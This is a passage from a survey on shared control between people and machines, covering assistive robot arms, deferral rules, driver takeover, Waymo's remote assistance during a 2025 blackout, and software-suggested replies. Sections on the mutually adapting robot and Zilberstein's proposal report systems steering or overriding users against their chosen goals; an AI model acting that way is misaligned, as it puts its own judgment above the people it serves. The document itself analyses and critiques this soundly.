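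Hindsight optimisation needs a list of goals. In 2018 Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained an assistant without one. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. During training, a person gave commands and the network received a reward based on the outcome. It could therefore learn which actions suit which commands without representing a goal. They tested the method on a spacecraft-landing game and on landing a small drone.

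This saves the designer from writing down the goals, but somebody has to supply the training runs and a reward signal. Fu and colleagues object that methods of this type can correct single actions but can't plan a sequence of subtasks, such as opening an oven and then putting food in it. These methods may also struggle with tasks unlike those in training.

### When the user picks a worse goal

Systems that share control usually assume the user's goal is correct. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that a user may choose an unstable grip, or stack something heavy on something fragile. They designed a robot that tries to steer the user towards a better goal but gives way if she insists.

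Their robot estimates the user's goal and her adaptability, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's goal when she sees the robot pursuing it. The software reads the joystick input and decides how the arm moves, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the user altogether. Nikolaidis and his co-authors therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for reaching the other, but it loses up to 0.32 points on each step where it seems to pursue a different goal from the user's. If later rewards weren't discounted, it would lose 0.96 points over three steps at the full penalty, slightly less than the extra point for the better goal, but 1.28 over four.

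They tested this with 51 people, who used a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then defined the other one as the better goal. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots:

- **The fixed robot** always went to the better bottle and ignored the joystick.
- **The following robot** inferred the user's preference and helped with it, much as in hindsight optimisation.
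- **The mutually adapting robot** tried to change the user's mind and gave way to those who insisted.

Of the 16 participants who worked with the mutually adapting robot, 9 went to the better bottle on the last trial, while only 2 of the 17 who worked with the following robot ever changed their goal. The fixed robot scored highest, but participants trusted it less than the mutually adapting one. Trust did not differ significantly between the following and mutually adapting robots, although with groups of only 16 and 17, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

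A warning might also explain the result on trust. The experimenters told people using the mutually adapting robot, or the one that followed the user, that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not report warning users of the fixed robot, who needed the warning most.

The experiment shows that people will often give in to a robot, but it doesn't show that they benefit, because nothing was wrong with the bottle they had chosen. The method is reasonable when the robot has information the user lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy to lift. But if the user prefers the drink in the left bottle, a robot that steers her away from it is putting its designer's reward function ahead of what its principal wants.

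### Training inference and assistance together

Engineers usually build the goal inference first and then write a rule for how much to help. Farhadi and colleagues argue that even an accurate belief can then lead to help at the wrong time, because a mistake in a narrow gap does more harm than one in open space. Their system, BRACE, trains both parts together. One neural network sets $\alpha$ from the state, the whole belief and the distance to obstacles. When the help turns out badly, training adjusts both this network and the goal inference.

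The researchers first trained the goal inference alone on recordings of people. The system succeeded in 81.5% of trials when they left the inference unchanged after that, compared with 94.9% after joint training.

In one experiment, 12 people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target, with five kinds of assistance. IDA, which pairs a human pilot with a software copilot, steps in only when it rates the expert copilot's action above the pilot's.

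| Assistance | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| The user sets $\alpha$ by hand | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Deep Q-learning, after Reddy and his co-authors | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

BRACE typically started a trial with $\alpha$ at about 0.28 and raised it to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Participants rated it highest overall, though a few preferred no assistance. The screen showed which goal the system had inferred and how much it was helping, which may explain some of the good ratings.

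A cursor is much easier to control than an arm, and the tests with arms used simulated users. In one of them, the "user" was the expert software with 30% random noise added to its commands. An assistant can do well on that test by smoothing out the noise, without inferring the user's goal.

Farhadi and his co-authors also prove that the best $\alpha$ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room. For the first result, they assume that help towards the true goal is worth more than the average help across all the goals. With the two cups, moving forward helps equally with both, so uncertainty about the cup is no reason to reduce assistance. Designers should reduce assistance when the possible goals call for different movements, rather than whenever the goal is unclear.

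### Goals that nobody listed in advance

An engineer can't write down every goal a user might have in a real kitchen. Fu and colleagues have a language model propose goals from a description of the scene and of what the user has done so far. Their method, a particle filter, keeps a set of guesses about the user's goal, such as "open the oven". It reweights these guesses as evidence arrives and replaces them over time.

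The software asks the language model for many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when a new proposal would probably repeat an old one. To estimate that probability, it uses

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ the number of goals proposed only once. Suppose that 20 proposals contain "open the oven" nine times, "pick up the sponge" six times, "pick up the mug" four times and "push the microwave" once. Then $\hat C$ is 0.95, which is the level at which the software stops. It drops the microwave and starts with beliefs of 47%, 32% and 21% in the others.

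Joystick inputs then update these beliefs in the usual way. When the probability of one goal passes 0.8, the robot begins to help, but only with $\alpha = 0.1$, so the user can always override it. If the user's input points away from what every listed goal requires, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account when it next lists goals. The language model also writes a short program for carrying out each goal, and uses recordings of the user's steering to improve these programs.

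Twelve participants used this particle-filter system, plain teleoperation, SAPS, and CASPER, which guesses the goal and then carries out the whole task itself. With the particle filter, they succeeded about as often as with teleoperation and took about as long, but they spent less of that time steering. Eleven liked the particle filter best, and one preferred teleoperation. Participants complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

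In a scene that was new to the robot, the particle filter reached a 100% success rate by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. In the first attempt, the robot had no programs for this scene, and users had to steer it through the entire task. The improvement may be partly due to the participants' own practice, because they repeated these tasks only with the particle filter.

In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) also work without a predefined list of goals, but they study only how to infer the goal. Their software finds reachable places the gripper could grasp and, as the arm moves, updates its estimate of how likely each is to be the target. When they replayed recordings of an operator driving a real arm, the software's estimate was within the correct set of places to grasp in all 20 steps. It took 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction.

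Replaying recordings makes the inference easier to measure, because an assisting robot would change the operator's inputs, but it does not show whether the inference is fast enough to be useful in practice. Each experiment had only one operator, who held the arm still for ten seconds before each step so that the software could process the scene.

### Steering a pretrained robot model

SAPS does not infer the user's goal. It uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained on many robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models can do many tasks but often fail if somebody moves the objects. Zhou and colleagues let the model drive the arm until the user touches the controls, and then combine the user's commands with the model's without retraining the model.

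They tested three ways to do this with 14 people, 13 of whom also used a real arm. The tasks on the real arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Success rates were as follows:

| Arrangement | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| The person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| $\alpha$ set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| The person takes over by touching the controls | 65.5% | 77.4% |

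The takeover rule, which never mixes the two commands, produced the highest figure on the real arm. In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone, and users reported a high workload. Zhou and her co-authors suggest that the workload was high because one task required a long movement directly against the model's, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. In all three shared arrangements, participants were at the controls for less than half the time on average.

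These results are hard to reconcile with the study by Fu and colleagues, in which 8 of 12 participants ranked SAPS last. One likely reason is that participants in the SAPS study watched the real arm through a webcam, which makes depth hard to judge, while those in Fu and colleagues' study sat next to it. When an expert user in the SAPS project worked in the same room as the arm, on three other tasks, teleoperation succeeded every time and equal blending 93% of the time. Assistance can't improve much when the user can already do the task well. Each team also found its own method to be the best.

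### The sense of control

Blending makes it harder for a user to predict what a push on the stick will do, because the result also depends on what the software has inferred. This can weaken her sense of agency, the feeling that her own actions cause what happens. Participants in the study by Fu and colleagues said SAPS "often resisted their inputs".

Performance and preference diverged most clearly for a man with quadriplegia who tested SAPS at home. He had lived with his injury for 20 years and had a lot of practice driving robot arms. On the real arm, he succeeded as often with SAPS as with teleoperation and finished 15.5% faster. Yet he ranked teleoperation first and rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared arrangements. For the 13 other users, sharing control reduced the workload from 53.8 to about 40. Zhou and colleagues think his expertise may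 explain the difference. He also had no training with SAPS, and they didn't tell him which arbitration rule was active.

He is one person, but others have reacted similarly. Zhou and her co-authors cite a 2017 study by Gopinath and others with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some users preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

An older, larger study found something similar. In *Integrating Human Inputs with Autonomous Behaviors on an Intelligent Wheelchair Platform*, Parikh, Grassi and colleagues (2007) had people drive a wheelchair through two rooms in manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes while solving arithmetic problems aloud and trying to pick up an object on the way. Even the manual mode prevented collisions. From 43 complete sets of data, they report that frustration and preference were both inversely related to performance.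 Taken literally, this means that people found the better-performing modes less frustrating but still didn't prefer them.

A designer can respond by keeping $\alpha$ low until the goal is clear, as BRACE does, or by showing the user what the software has inferred. Chen and colleagues do this through the movement of the arm itself. While the software is unsure of the goal, it adds resistance that depends on the angle $\phi$ between the user's push and the direction the software would take:

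$$d(\phi) = d_1 - d_2 \cos\phi$$

With $d_1 = 10$ and $d_2 = 6$, the resistance is 4 if she pushes towards the inferred goal, 10 if sideways and 16 if directly away from it. The arm therefore feels sluggish when she and the software disagree, so she can notice the disagreement without looking at a separate screen. Once its confidence passes a threshold, the software pulls the arm towards the goal instead. In user studies with two kinds of controller, this improved performance, agreement between person and robot, and users' ratings.

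The signal hinders the user when the software is wrong. If she wants a third cup that isn't on the list of possible goals, the arm will be hardest to move just when she is trying to correct it.

### Small studies, and few of the intended users

Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically means the researchers ran no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. In studies with more than two participants, the median was 10. If ten people each choose between two equally good systems, seven or more will pick the same one about a third of the time, so a seven-to-three preference is weak evidence that one system is better.

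Small studies can still detect large differences in speed or success if each participant does many trials. In the BRACE study, each of the 12 participants did 72 trials with each kind of assistance, and the rise in success rate from 72% to 98% can't reasonably be attributed to luck. But more trials by the same 12 people can't show how the system would work for people with different injuries, whose steering may not fit the noisy-rationality model.

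Disabled people are largely missing from the evidence. Farhadi and colleagues screened their participants for neurological diseases that could affect movement, and the 14 people in the main SAPS study were able-bodied. Parikh and colleagues showed their wheelchair at a rehabilitation centre, where it was well received, but they couldn't test it with disabled drivers because it was too large and difficult to transport. The results are also hard to combine because researchers often invent measures for their own tasks and have no common benchmark.

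## When should a system hand a decision back to a person?

The takeover rule in Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm tests is an example of traded control, in which the person and the system take turns being in control. The designer doesn't need a rule for blending their inputs, but does need one for when to switch control between them.

In those tests the person made that choice by touching the controls. A system that works while nobody is watching has to make it too, either by handing over all control or by deferring a single decision. Every handover interrupts the person and takes time, and the person may know less than the system about what has just happened.

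### When is a question worth its cost?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz treats when to hand a decision back as a comparison of expected utilities. The system can act on its guess about what the user wants, ask the user, or do nothing, and it should pick whichever is worth most on average.

The robot arm is again choosing between two cups. The software assigns probability $p$ to the user wanting the left cup. Fetching the cup she wants gains 4 points, and fetching the other one loses 6. Asking her loses 1 point but reveals which cup she wants, so the arm can then fetch it and gain 4.

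$$\text{act: } 4p - 6(1 - p) = 10p - 6 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 4 - 1 = 3$$

Acting is better only if $p$ is above 0.9. If a question subtracts 3 points, perhaps because she is on the phone, asking is worth only 1 point and the threshold falls to 0.7.

These thresholds assume that the arm can do something useful whatever she answers. Horvitz's own test system, LookOut, was in a different position. It read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment, and offered to fill in her calendar. If she didn't want an appointment, a question gained nothing. With the same points as before, asking is then worth $4p - 1$, or $4p - 3$ if the question costs 3:

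| Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ below 0.25 | $p$ from 0.25 to 0.83 | $p$ above 0.83 |
| 3 | $p$ below 0.6 | Never | $p$ above 0.6 |

The thresholds also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If she is in a hurry, inaction harms her more, which lowers it.

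LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the relevant week in the calendar and left the rest to the user. It waited before offering help because Horvitz had found that people wanted to spend time on a message first, and more time on longer ones. The timing data came from only "several users", and he doesn't report a test of whether the whole system saved users effort.

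### When the person is slow or mistaken

The calculation for the cups assumes that the user answers correctly and at once. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $3 - 10e$, and the confidence above which the arm should act without asking falls to $0.9 - e$. With one wrong answer in ten, that threshold is 0.8. Her errors weaken the case for asking, much as they did in the off-switch calculation. Delay weakens it too. If each second of waiting loses 0.1 points, an answer that takes ten seconds doubles the penalty for asking and also lowers the threshold to 0.8.

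The person may also never answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked on this problem in the early 2000s, with software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. An assistant that waited indefinitely for one absent user held up everyone else. The researchers solved this with a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who holds a decision, for how long, and who gets it next. The plan can include steps that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting.

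Suppose that the user of the robot arm answers 70% of the time, always correctly, and that the cost of 1 point covers both the question and the wait:

| Strategy | Value if $p$ = 0.8 | Value if $p$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Ask, and do nothing if there is no answer | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ask, and act on the guess if there is no answer | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At a confidence of 0.8, the best of these strategies is for the arm to ask first and go ahead if she doesn't reply. At 0.5, the arm should still ask, but it should stay put if she doesn't reply. So a designer needs to decide what the system does when nobody answers, as well as when it should ask.

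### Learning which decisions to pass on

A single confidence threshold also does not account for what the person is good at. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving project, as saying in 2012 that the technology could not yet reliably handle two situations. One was a plastic bag blowing in front of the car, which the car can ignore, and the other was a police officer signalling traffic to stop.

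Suppose the software judges bags correctly 80% of the time and officers 70% of the time, while a person looking at the camera picture judges bags correctly 75% of the time and officers 95% of the time. If the two situations are equally common, the software alone is right in 75% of cases. If it defers whenever its confidence is below 85%, it passes every case to the person, who is right in 85% of them. If it defers only in the officer cases, accuracy rises to 87.5% and the person gets half as many questions.

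In learning to defer, as Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named it in 2018, software picks up such a rule from data. Training uses past cases that include the person's decisions, and it adjusts the software's own answers together with the choice of which cases to pass on. For a case $x$, the system should defer if

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) - c > P(\text{software is right} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking, measured on the same scale. Training both parts together lets the software concentrate on the cases it will keep.

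A rule for handing back decisions is weakest in its estimate of how well and how quickly the person will respond. Zilberstein notes that people's competence changes as they learn, sometimes from very little experience, and that even skilled people make mistakes. People also need time to switch from other tasks, and they need more when they are tired. A rule trained on experienced staff in the morning may therefore defer too often to a new employee at night.

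### How long does a driver need to take over?

A Level 3 car, which drives itself under certain conditions, must give the driver enough warning to take the wheel. Researchers mostly use driving simulators to measure how long drivers take to do so. Participants ride in automated mode, often while reading or doing another task, until they get a signal to take over. The takeover time runs from the signal until they have resumed control.

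The results of takeover experiments depend a lot on the design of the test. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers to take over when nothing dangerous was happening and gave them no deadline. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. In an earlier experiment by Gold and others, drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

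A quick takeover doesn't show that the driver understands the situation. Merat and others found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after automation ended before their steering was stable. Steady steering is only an indirect sign of awareness, but the delay suggests that a driver can have her hands on the wheel well before she is driving normally. At 108 km/h, a car travels 210 metres in 7 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40.

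The person also has to be aware of the situation before reaching the hazard. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers who had not looked across a curve some 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. He warns against handing over control in fairly dense traffic or where a pedestrian might suddenly appear. A car that needs help in those conditions has to request it earlier or be able to manage without a response.

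### Systems that can wait for help

Zilberstein calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate by itself under some conditions but may need a person to finish the task. He distinguishes two types by what their planning software knows about people:

- **Type I** plans as if it were the only one acting. A robot vacuum cleaner may not know that somebody could carry it upstairs. The Mars rover Curiosity also belongs here, since it enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers to send a new plan.
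- **Type II** includes possible human actions in its plan, along with the uncertainty about them. A vacuum cleaner of this type could text its owner to ask for a lift to the second floor.

A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. Otherwise it has reached a dead end, like a rover whose battery is empty and can no longer be charged. A type II semi-autonomous system is strong if it always maintains a safe state, given a stated model of what people will do, and weak if it lacks this guarantee.

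The guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Zilberstein assumes that people respond eventually, but not that they respond on time or without mistakes. For example, a Level 3 car may be approaching the end of the motorway, where its software can no longer drive. If the designer assumes that drivers always take over within ten seconds, the car counts as strong if it gives ten seconds' warning. But if the driver might be asleep, the car must also be able to stop somewhere safe by itself to count as strong.

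He proposes building strong systems with planning software that first keeps the system in a live state and only then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. A system often has to start before it has a plan for every situation it could meet, but he expects that a fairly small partial plan can often cover all the safety cases even if it doesn't yet reach the goal. The system should also override human actions that lead to a dead end, and have ways of idling that give people more time. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and a research programme, and includes no experiment.

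### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ staff who answer the vehicles' questions from an office. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Most of the other companies' letters describe a similar division of work:

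| Company | What the remote person can do | What the vehicle decides |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice, for instance about an unusual road closure | Whether and how to follow it |
| Motional | Approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path | Whether the manoeuvre is safe at that moment |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | Whether to accept, adjust, delay or reject them |
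| Waymo | Answer a question or suggest a path | Whether to use the answer |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | Whether to grant direct control |

Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of its letter to Senator Markey, it had used the tool only in training. Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers.

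A vehicle's ability to reject a remote assistant's advice protects it less than it may seem to. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. A remote assistant had given the car incorrect information, and the car relied on it. A car can reject a path that would hit something it detects. But it requests help when it cannot interpret a situation with confidence, so it may have little basis for detecting that the answer is wrong.

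Only Waymo has published figures that allow an estimate of how many cars each assistant serves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some of the fleet is parked. Each assistant answers a request, typically within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars.

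The number of cars per person is a poor measure of the cars' independence unless one also knows how often they request help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but that share could have dropped without a fall in the total number of requests.

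Markey's office also worries about transmission delay, particularly because about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. According to research the office cites, a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. When assistants only advise a car that keeps driving itself, the extra tenth of a second from abroad matters much less than the time it takes to reach a free assistant.

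### What happened when hundreds of cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

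Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the cars began sending far more requests than usual, replies took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections until somebody replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

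Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. The total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many were waiting for an answer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's percentage.

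The harm fell largely on people who had never ordered a ride. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

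Nearly all of these cars were in a live state by Zilberstein's definition, since they could still finish their trips once somebody answered. Being able to reach the goal later is too weak a test of safety for a car stopped in an intersection because, unlike a stationary rover on Mars, the car can block others, such as an ambulance behind it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". A simple queue calculation supports his view. If each request takes an assistant 20 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 210 requests a minute, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 14 minutes. If 829 cars each sent a request every three minutes, they alone would send about 276 a minute, and the queue would at first grow by 66 cars a minute. Waymo hasn't published the real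 rates, but any fixed staff can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, and a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once.

In a surge, Horvitz's rule gives the wrong answer if the penalty for asking stays fixed, because each question also delays the other cars in the queue. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the robot arm was right to act on less confidence. A car can't simply do the same at a dark intersection, where a wrong guess can kill someone. It needs a reason to be more confident, or somewhere to wait out of the way.

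Waymo's main remedy is that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, where a dark signal is much more likely to be out of service. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explained that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at these lights. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake could also block roads, cut mobile connections and raise questions that a message about traffic lights doesn't answer.

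Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants treat each request separately. A company can also limit demand on its assistants before a queue forms. Zoox monitors its assistants' workload and puts fewer robotaxis into service when it is too high. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote staff to cars and for a date by which it would have more capacity. Waymo declined to give either.

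## What changes when people deal with each other through the system?

The driver of an assisted car often has to settle something with another person, such as who goes first at a junction. The software affects that exchange because the other person sees how the car moves but not which movements the driver chose. Something similar happens when someone answers a message with a reply that software suggested. In both cases, people deal with each other partly through a machine, and a wrong guess about which choices were the user's can change how they treat each other.

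### Three parties and what each has to infer

To describe shared control when another person is involved, Dragan's game needs that person as a third player, $O$, with her own reward function and action $u_O$. She can't see the user's input $u_H$ and the software's input $u_R$ separately, so she responds to the combined action $a = f(u_H, u_R)$.

| Party | What it can observe | What it has to infer |
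|---|---|---|
| The system | The user's input and the other person's movements | What the user wants, and how the other person will react |
| The user | Her own input and what the machine did with it | What the machine will do next, and how that will look from outside |
| The other person | The combined action | Whether a human or a machine chose it, and what the user wants |

The system's two problems meet in one calculation. It looks for the input that is best for the user on average, given its belief $b$ about what she wants and its forecast of the other person's response:

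$$u_R = \arg\max_{u} \sum_{\theta_H} b(\theta_H)\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_H(x, a, u_O; \theta_H)\right] \qquad a = f(u_H, u), \quad u_O \sim P(\cdot \mid x, a)$$

Predicting how another person will respond is harder than it was for the fully autonomous car, because the response depends on who that person thinks is driving. A pedestrian who believes a machine is driving may step out and trust it to stop. That belief is dangerous if the driver is steering by hand and looking elsewhere.

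The other person also draws conclusions about the user. Suppose that a car brakes sharply for no visible reason, and that 20% of drivers are careless. Careless drivers do this in 10% of encounters, careful ones in 1%, and the software in 5% whoever is in the seat. If $q$ is the probability that the software chose the action, then

$$P(a \mid \theta_H) = (1 - q)\, P_{\text{human}}(a \mid \theta_H) + q\, P_{\text{machine}}(a)$$

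| What the other person believes | Chance that the driver is careless |
|---|---|
| The driver braked ($q = 0$) | 71% |
| Either is equally likely ($q = 0.5$) | 38% |
| The software braked ($q = 1$) | 20%, as before |

So a person who doesn't know about the software judges the driver too harshly, and a person who does know learns less about her from anything the car does. A driver who considerately makes room for somebody therefore gets less credit for it. The formula also assumes that either the human or the machine chose the action. When both are steering, there may be no correct answer about which of them chose it, even for the driver.

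### A powered wheelchair in a street market

Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, tested Qolo, a powered wheelchair that carries its user standing up, among shoppers at a farmers' market and a Christmas market in Lausanne. Under shared control, the rider chose the direction and the software steered around people. In the autonomous mode, the software drove the wheelchair toward a fixed point further down the street. The researchers tried two methods of avoiding obstacles in that mode, one of which the shared mode also used.

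| | Shared control | Autonomous, same avoidance method | Autonomous, other avoidance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance to a pedestrian | 1.20 m | 1.08 m | 1.19 m |
| Contacts with pedestrians | 3 in 16 trials | 2 in 20 | 2 in 16 |

The chair used the same avoidance method in both modes, but it kept 12 centimetres more distance when a human chose the direction. It took about as long to arrive in either mode. The researchers note that there were too few contacts to show which mode is safer.

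The measurements didn't capture the clearest difference, which was that the autonomous chair sometimes drove into shops or into the middle of a queue. A rider knows that people in a queue are waiting for something, but software that only avoids obstacles treats the queue as a row of obstacles with gaps. Paez-Granados and colleagues found shared control "more natural" and write that in most tests bystanders didn't notice the robot. This is their own impression, and two of them hold patents on Qolo and shares in the company that owns it.

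The rider had the least influence over the chair in the densest crowds. From the sparsest to the densest crowds, the software's contribution to the chair's movement rose from 51% to 69%, and agreement between the rider's direction and the chair's fell from 82% to 72%. She may not have minded, because a dense crowd leaves little choice of path.

In *CoNav Chair* (2025), 21 people without disabilities drove another wheelchair through a building in manual, shared and autonomous modes. Shared control led to significantly fewer collisions, and participants perceived it as safer. This supports shared control for getting around indoors, but avoiding door frames is a different skill from moving through a market without offending people.

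### Who gets the blame for the car's driving?

Some drivers of assisted cars worry about how they look to others. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports users' reasons for switching off Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which drives while a human supervises. One reason was embarrassment. One user's car signalled a lane change and another driver made room, but the change turned out to be unnecessary. The user felt like "the worst driver on the road" and wanted a bumper sticker to apologise. Another user switched the system off near a woman with a dog. The user didn't expect the car to hit them, but it might have turned badly, and the woman would have thought the user was steering.

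These drivers are guessing what other people think, and the study did not ask those people. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* provides some evidence from the other side, describing research in which pedestrians said they would look to the "driver" of an automated car for confirmation. Eye contact made an encounter calmer, and a driver on the phone or reading a newspaper caused stress. Pedestrians may therefore rely on the wrong signal, because a distracted-looking driver is a bad sign in an ordinary car but means very little in an automated one. The pedestrians also wanted automated cars to display their mode and next action.

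How people interpret a manoeuvre can matter even when it is safe. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* gives the example of an automated car that has enough room to change lanes but makes a driver who is approaching much faster brake. If a human had done this, the approaching driver would take it as deliberate obstruction and get annoyed. This is an argument from everyday driving, not an experimental result. The problem is more pressing with an assisted car because there is a person in the driver's seat for others to be annoyed with.

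A light that shows when the software is driving would solve part of this. In the braking example, it would leave the other person's opinion of the driver at 20%. But it would also let people single out automated cars, and *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports that human drivers take advantage of them. People could also excuse the driver too much, since the driver chose to switch the system on and is supposed to be supervising it.

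Designers have mostly thought about explaining the machine to its user. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes three roles for AI in vehicles. In one of them, the AI takes over to prevent a crash and then explains what it did. For example, an electric scooter tells its rider that it braked to prevent a collision. A cyclist who had to swerve behind the scooter would get no explanation.

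### Replies that software suggests

Conversation is easier to study than traffic because researchers can vary what the machine contributes and separately ask what the other person believed. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) did this with smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. The researchers had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text and randomly decided whether smart replies were available to each person separately. Participants could not see whether their partner had them.

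People used the suggestions for about 14% of their messages, and having them available increased the number of messages per minute by about 10%. Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment of access to estimate how using the suggestions affected the partner. A plain comparison of heavy and light users would be misleading, because someone who already likes her partner may choose friendly suggestions more often. The more smart replies a person sent, the more cooperative the partner found her and the closer the partner felt to her. A likely reason is that the suggestions tend to be cheerful.

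But the more people believed that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated the partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. People were also poor at detecting smart replies. Suspected and actual use had a correlation of 0.22, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Many people therefore benefited from smart replies without being suspected, while others were blamed for sentences they had written themselves.

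Suspicion may not have caused the bad ratings. The researchers randomised access to smart replies but not what people believed, so somebody who found her partner cold might have concluded afterwards that a machine was writing. The same problem affects *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, which surveyed 406 people about others they remembered and found that respondents had less trust in those they thought used generative AI more.

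Experiments that attach a label to a message avoid this problem, because the researchers decide what the recipient believes. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) lists several in which people judged the sender of a greeting, thanks or an apology as less warm if a label mentioned AI. The paper asks whether this is because people count the use of AI against the sender or because they treat the message as weaker evidence about her, as in the braking example.

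These two explanations predict different results for unfriendly messages. If AI use counts against the sender, a labelled message that blames someone should make her look even worse. If the label only weakens the evidence, it should make her look less cold. In their first study, 119 people read a message from a fictional friend and rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and how likely a cold person, would be to write like that. The score is

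$$\frac{\text{rating for a warm person}}{\text{rating for a warm person} + \text{rating for a cold person}}$$

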